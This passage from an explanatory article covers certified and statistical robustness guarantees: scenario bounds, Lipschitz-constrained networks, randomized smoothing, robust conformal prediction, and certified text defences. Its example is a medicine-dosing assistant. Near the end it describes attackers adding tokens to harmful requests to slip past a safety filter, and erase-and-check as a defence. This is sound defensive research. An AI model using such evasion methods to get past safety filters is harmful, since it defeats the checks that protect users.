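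The number of tests needed grows very quickly with the number of input dimensions. A circle of radius 0.1 fills 3 percent of a unit square, but a ball of the same radius fills only about 10⁻¹⁴⁰ of a 100-dimensional unit cube. Covering that cube with one ball per test would take more than 10¹³⁹ tests.

Knowing which way the output changes can sometimes replace a limit on how fast it changes. If the calculator's output never falls when either number rises, a single test with both numbers at their maximum gives an upper bound on the output for every patient. Samari and colleagues classify this property, monotonicity, as structural. The developer still has to prove that the calculator has it.

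### From a violation probability to a worst case

Random tests leave larger gaps than a grid does, but they can still give a worst-case bound. *Performance Bounds for the Scenario Approach* (Mohajerin Esfahani, Sutter and Lygeros, 2013) compares a scenario solution whose violation probability is at most ε with the robust optimum, the best solution that satisfies the constraint under every possible condition. The paper assumes that the constraint has a Lipschitz constant L with respect to the sampled condition, and that a ball of radius r around every permitted condition has a probability of at least g(r) under the test distribution.

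For the dose ceiling, the argument is short. Suppose some patient's dose exceeds the ceiling by δ. Then every patient less than δ/L away also exceeds it, and such patients have a probability of at least g(δ/L). Since the violation probability is at most ε, g(δ/L) can be at most ε, which means that

δ ≤ L × g⁻¹(ε).

For a general convex problem, let J be the robust optimum and J_N the optimum for N samples. The theorem states that

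0 ≤ J − J_N ≤ C × L × g⁻¹(ε),

with the same confidence level as the limit on the violation probability. The constant C measures how much the optimum can worsen when the constraint becomes stricter. The engineer can calculate it from any solution that satisfies every constraint with room to spare. For a ceiling, C is 1.

After 10,000 random tests, the violation probability of the single-number ceiling is at most 0.03 percent, with 95 percent confidence. The table shows the resulting bounds for calculators with different numbers of inputs, assuming that test patients are spread evenly over the permitted range, the highest tested dose is 0.92 times the safe maximum, and L is 5.

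| Numbers describing a patient | Bound on the worst dose after 10,000 tests | Tests needed for a bound of 1.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.02 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 1.34 | 770,000 |
| 5 | 2.34 | 6.4 billion |
| 10 | 4.97 | 1.5 × 10²⁰ |

Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues think this exponential growth is probably unavoidable when samples have to bound the robust optimum. The bound also depends on testing every kind of patient. If the test distribution almost never produces some kinds, g is tiny and the bound is useless.

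The margin on top of the sampled solution is necessary. In one simple problem, the sampled solution violates the worst-case constraint with probability 1, however many samples the engineer draws. A random draw almost never includes the exact worst condition, so the highest sampled dose is almost always a little below the true maximum.

### Networks with a known Lipschitz constant

These bounds need a proven upper limit on L. CLEVER estimates L from sampled slopes, but *Stochastic Sample Approximations of (Local) Moduli of Continuity* (Nazarov, Gehret and colleagues, 2025) notes that the steepest sampled slope is only a lower bound. Methods that analyse the network directly can compute L exactly or bound it from above, but they don't scale well. With a 60-second limit, an exact method handled networks with 3 hidden layers of 64 units, while an upper-bound method handled 9 layers but overestimated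 L by a wide margin.

A developer can instead design the network so that L is known. A network's constant is at most the product of its layers' constants, but this product is often far too high. If each of 32 layers could stretch distances by 20 percent, the product would be 342. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) avoid this in *LipNeXt* by building an image classifier from operations that never increase distances, so its constant is at most 1. For a classifier that chooses between two labels by the sign of a single score, the formula behind CLEVER then gives a safe radius equal to the score's distance from zero. One run of the network therefore certifies the label for every alteration within that radius.

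The largest version has 2 billion parameters. On ImageNet, it labelled 41.2 percent of images correctly with a proof that no alteration of size 0.14 or less could change the label. A version trained for larger alterations labelled 22.4 percent correctly with a proof covering alterations up to size 1. The two versions labelled 57 and 41 percent of unaltered images correctly, respectively, when no proof was required. Hu and colleagues did not use attention, the mechanism that relates the parts of a text in a language model, because its Lipschitz constant is hard to control.

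### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gives any classifier a known rate of change by adding noise to its inputs. Suppose patients can send the assistant a photograph of a pill, and a classifier names the drug. The software makes many copies of the photograph and adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of each copy. It then classifies all the copies and reports the most common label.

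Let p be the probability that a noisy copy gets the label "aspirin", and suppose p is above one half. An attacker who alters the photograph by a distance d shifts the cloud of noisy copies by d. Probability rises most for the copies furthest in the direction of the shift. The attack therefore does the most damage if the classifier labels every copy "aspirin" up to some cut-off in that direction and gives another label beyond it.

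A share p of the original copies lies below the cut-off, so the cut-off is at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from the photograph. Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. After the shift, the share of copies below the cut-off is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ).

This stays above one half, and "aspirin" keeps its majority, as long as

d < σΦ⁻¹(p).

Every other classifier with the same p loses at most as many votes, so the radius σΦ⁻¹(p) holds for all of them. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved this in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), along with the fact that no larger radius can be guaranteed if p is all the developer knows about the classifier.

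A finite number of noisy copies can therefore cover infinitely many altered photographs, because the only unknown is p. The developer generates the noise, so the copies are independent draws from the right distribution. If all 10,000 copies get the label "aspirin", the zero-failure bound implies with 95 percent confidence that p is at least 99.97 percent. The radius is then 3.43σ, or 0.86 for a σ of 0.25. With 100,000 copies it would be 4.01σ, so using ten times as many copies increases the radius by only 17 percent.

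The noise provides the smoothness that the earlier bounds had to assume. For any classifier, Φ⁻¹(p) changes at a rate of at most 1/σ as the photograph changes. This holds even for Goodfellow's staircase network, because averaging over the noise removes its sudden jumps.

The software can compute a certificate for each photograph as it arrives. If an attacker has altered the photograph by less than the certified radius, the original would have received the same label, though that label may still be wrong. Each certificate also has its own chance of error, so at 99.9 percent confidence per photograph, as many as 10,000 out of 10 million could be false.

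Cohen and colleagues reported the certified accuracy of their ImageNet classifiers, the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly and certifies up to a given radius. It was 49 percent for a radius of 0.5, 37 percent for 1 and 12 percent for 3. An alteration of size 1 could change one pixel from black to white or 1,000 pixels by 8 brightness levels out of 255. More noise allows larger radii but hides more of the picture. Accuracy on unaltered images was 67 percent for the classifier used at a radius of 0.5 and 44 percent for the one used at 3.

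In 2019, smoothing certified 37 percent of images at a radius of 1, more than the 22.4 percent that the largest LipNeXt network certifies now. However, LipNeXt's certificates hold with certainty and need only one run per image.

Recent work has reduced the conflict between small and large radii. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, choose a noise level for each image. The proof still holds if the chosen level is constant within the certified radius, so they use a second smoothed model to choose the level and certify that choice too. The error probabilities of the two certificates add. On ImageNet, the method did 8.6, 17.1 and 9.1 percent better than earlier ones at radii of 0.5, 1 and 1.5. On the smaller CIFAR-10 images, it took about 60 percent more computation than ordinary smoothing. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) uses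 a formula for how noise passes through the network and reports certification nearly ten times as fast.

### Local checks on a random sample

Certified accuracy combines a worst-case guarantee around each image with an average over test images. *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (Blohm, Indri et al., 2025) extends this combination to describe the whole classifier. The method draws random inputs and runs a local checker on each one to find the distance to the nearest input that the classifier labels differently. It also records the classifier's confidence score for its chosen label, a number between 0 and 1.

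Blohm and colleagues want to support claims such as "predictions with a score of at least 0.9 are stable within a distance of 0.01". For one claim fixed in advance, the zero-failure bound applies, and about 46,000 inputs without a counterexample would show with 99 percent confidence that counterexamples have a probability below 1 in 10,000. They use a sample of 989,534 inputs so that they can test every combination of score and distance at once. This number doesn't depend on the number of pixels, labels or weights, because each input matters only through its score and distance, and the sets of possible counterexamples have a VC dimension of 2.

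Suppose the sample contains no counterexample to a claim. Then, among inputs with a high enough score, the share that violates the claim is below

ε / p_min,

where ε is the limit on the probability of a counterexample and p_min is a lower bound on the share of inputs with a high enough score. With an ε of 1 in 10,000 and a p_min of 1 percent, up to 1 percent of these predictions may still be less stable than claimed. A cheaper version with 31,635 inputs allows 5 percent.

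The guarantee also depends on the local checker. A formal verifier gives a distance within which the label provably can't change, but an attack can overestimate that distance. Blohm and colleagues used an attack for their largest networks, which had about 9.5 million parameters.

In 211 of 230 trials on 40 networks, results on separate test images were consistent with the guarantee. Most of the 19 exceptions came from a few splits of the data. One possible reason is that Blohm and colleagues made their samples by adding noise to existing images, so the samples and the test images may have had different distributions. If the total variation distance between these distributions is Λ, the limit becomes

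(ε + Λ) / (p_min − Λ).

With the larger sample, a Λ of 0.1 percentage points raises the limit from 1 percent to about 12 percent, and a Λ of 0.5 points removes it.

The medicines developer could use the same idea if a verifier could check every permitted rewording of a question. Suppose the verifier finds that no permitted rewording of the 10,000 test questions produces an overdose. Then, with 95 percent confidence, at most 0.03 percent of questions from the test distribution have a permitted rewording that produces one. This bound covers an attacker who rewords a randomly drawn question in the worst permitted way, but not one who also chooses the question.

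Exact local checking is NP-hard, so the time it takes can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Faster verifiers calculate a range for every unit in the network and combine these ranges, which can give very loose results. Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, give a tiny example in which simple ranges put the output between −56 and 32, although it lies between −33 and 18.9. They estimate the ranges from random samples instead, which lets them certify alterations up to 3.6 times as large as worst-case verifiers could, but with 99 percent confidence instead of certainty. They also rely on extreme value theory to bound how far the true range extends beyond the samples, so the method shares CLEVER's weakness.

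### Conformal sets that survive small attacks

Conformal prediction loses its coverage guarantee when an attacker alters the new input. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) restores the guarantee with a verifier. In one of the two versions of its method, VRCP, the verifier calculates the lowest score that each label could get from any input near the one received, and the prediction set includes every label whose lowest score is below the usual threshold. The unaltered input is one of these nearby inputs, so the set includes every label that standard conformal prediction would have included for it. Coverage therefore can't fall below the guaranteed level.

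The other version uses the verifier only during calibration. It replaces each calibration score with the highest score that any nearby input could produce, which raises the threshold. This makes deployment faster, but the developer must choose the size of the attack in advance.

On CIFAR-10, which has ten labels, the target was 90 percent coverage. Under attack, ordinary conformal prediction covered 87.8 percent of images with an average of 1.7 labels per set. The first version of VRCP covered 98.6 percent with an average of 4.5 labels, and an earlier method based on smoothing returned all ten labels every time. VRCP more than doubled the average set size to guard against an attack that had reduced coverage by about two points. Jeary and colleagues tested small and medium-sized networks. They expect exact verifiers to be too slow for large networks and approximate verifiers too loose.

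Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025), in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, need no verifier. Their method, RCP1, adds random noise once to each calibration example and once to the new input. The noisy examples are still exchangeable, so coverage on unaltered inputs is at least 1 − α. By the formula for randomized smoothing, an attack of size r can lower it to no less than

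Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − r/σ).

With σ = 0.5 and r = 0.25, an attack could reduce coverage from 90 percent to 78 percent. A developer who wants at least 90 percent coverage under attack therefore calibrates for 96.3 percent.

RCP1 took under 3 minutes to process 5,000 ImageNet images, while a method with 128 noisy copies per image took almost 6 hours for sets of similar size. However, its guarantee holds on average over the noise. Zargarbashi and colleagues warn that an attacker can break it if the noise is fixed, so the software has to draw new noise that the attacker can't predict.

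Low error rates rise quickly under attack. If a conformal threshold has an average error rate of 1 in 10,001, an attack of size σ can raise it to 0.33 percent, or 33,000 errors in 10 million queries. An attack of size 2σ can raise it to 4.3 percent. VRCP and RCP1 also assume that the attacker starts from an input drawn the same way as the calibration examples.

### Certified defences for text

Smoothing works directly with a language model if its inputs are measurements. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applies it to numerical features of network traffic. In every comparison, the share of inputs that withstood an attack exceeded the certified accuracy, by up to 30 percentage points. This somewhat overstates the gap, because the measured share excludes inputs the detector misclassified before the attack, while certified accuracy counts them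 as failures.

Typed questions are harder because a word can't be changed by a small amount. A developer could add noise to the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model, but replacing a single word can change those numbers greatly. Answers also vary too much in wording for a majority vote. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) notes that smoothing is designed for classification and typically needs tens or hundreds of thousands of noisy copies of each input. With 100,000 copies of each question, the 10 million queries would take a trillion runs.

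Certified defences for text therefore mostly protect classifiers, such as a filter that decides whether a question is harmful. They replace distance with a list of permitted edits. If each of 40 words has five permitted synonyms, a question has about 10³¹ versions. Nobody can test them all, but a verifier can calculate a range that contains the classifier's output for every version. Jia and colleagues did this for small text classifiers in 2019.

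Another defence hides random words instead of adding noise, as Zeng and colleagues did in 2021. Suppose a filter classifies many copies of a 40-word question, each showing only 4 random words, and takes a majority vote. If an attacker replaces 2 words, both are hidden in 81 percent of the copies, so those copies don't change. The attacker can change at most 19 percent of the votes, so a label with more than 69 percent of them is safe. But the filter must classify the question from a tenth of its words. If each copy showed 20 words, the attacker could affect 76 percent of the copies, and even a unanimous vote would give no guarantee.

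Erase-and-check, which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2023, protects a filter against text that an attacker adds to a harmful request. Suppose the attacker can add up to 20 tokens at the end. Erase-and-check runs the filter on the full text and on the 20 shorter versions made by deleting the last token, the last two tokens and so on. It rejects the text if the filter flags any version. One of the versions is the original request, so if the filter flags the original, the attack fails whatever the attacker added.

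This turns an ordinary test of the filter into a guarantee against every such ending. If the filter catches all of 100 randomly drawn harmful requests, it misses at most 3 percent of such requests, with 95 percent confidence, and no ending of up to 20 tokens can raise that limit. The method needs 21 runs per question and causes more false alarms, since a harmless question now has 21 chances to look harmful. If the attacker could insert the tokens anywhere, the filter would have to check far more versions. The method also does not protect against an attacker who rewrites the request or finds one that the filter already misses.

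All these defences assume that the permitted edits leave the right answer unchanged. In text about medicines, a tiny edit can change the right answer. Adding a zero turns 5 milligrams into 50, and deleting "not" can reverse an instruction. If a certificate guaranteed the same answer before and after such an edit, it would guarantee a mistake in one of the two cases. A narrower list of permitted edits avoids this but covers less of what an attacker could type.

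The dose calculator is a more promising place for a worst-case bound. The language model would extract the patient's weight and kidney function from the question, the calculator would compute the dose, and ordinary code would copy it into the answer. Whatever the user typed, the dose would be at most 96 percent of the safe maximum for the numbers the calculator received. But if the language model misread 70 pounds as 70 kilograms, the calculator would return a dose suited to someone more than twice as heavy. The developer would still have only a bound on how often such errors occur.
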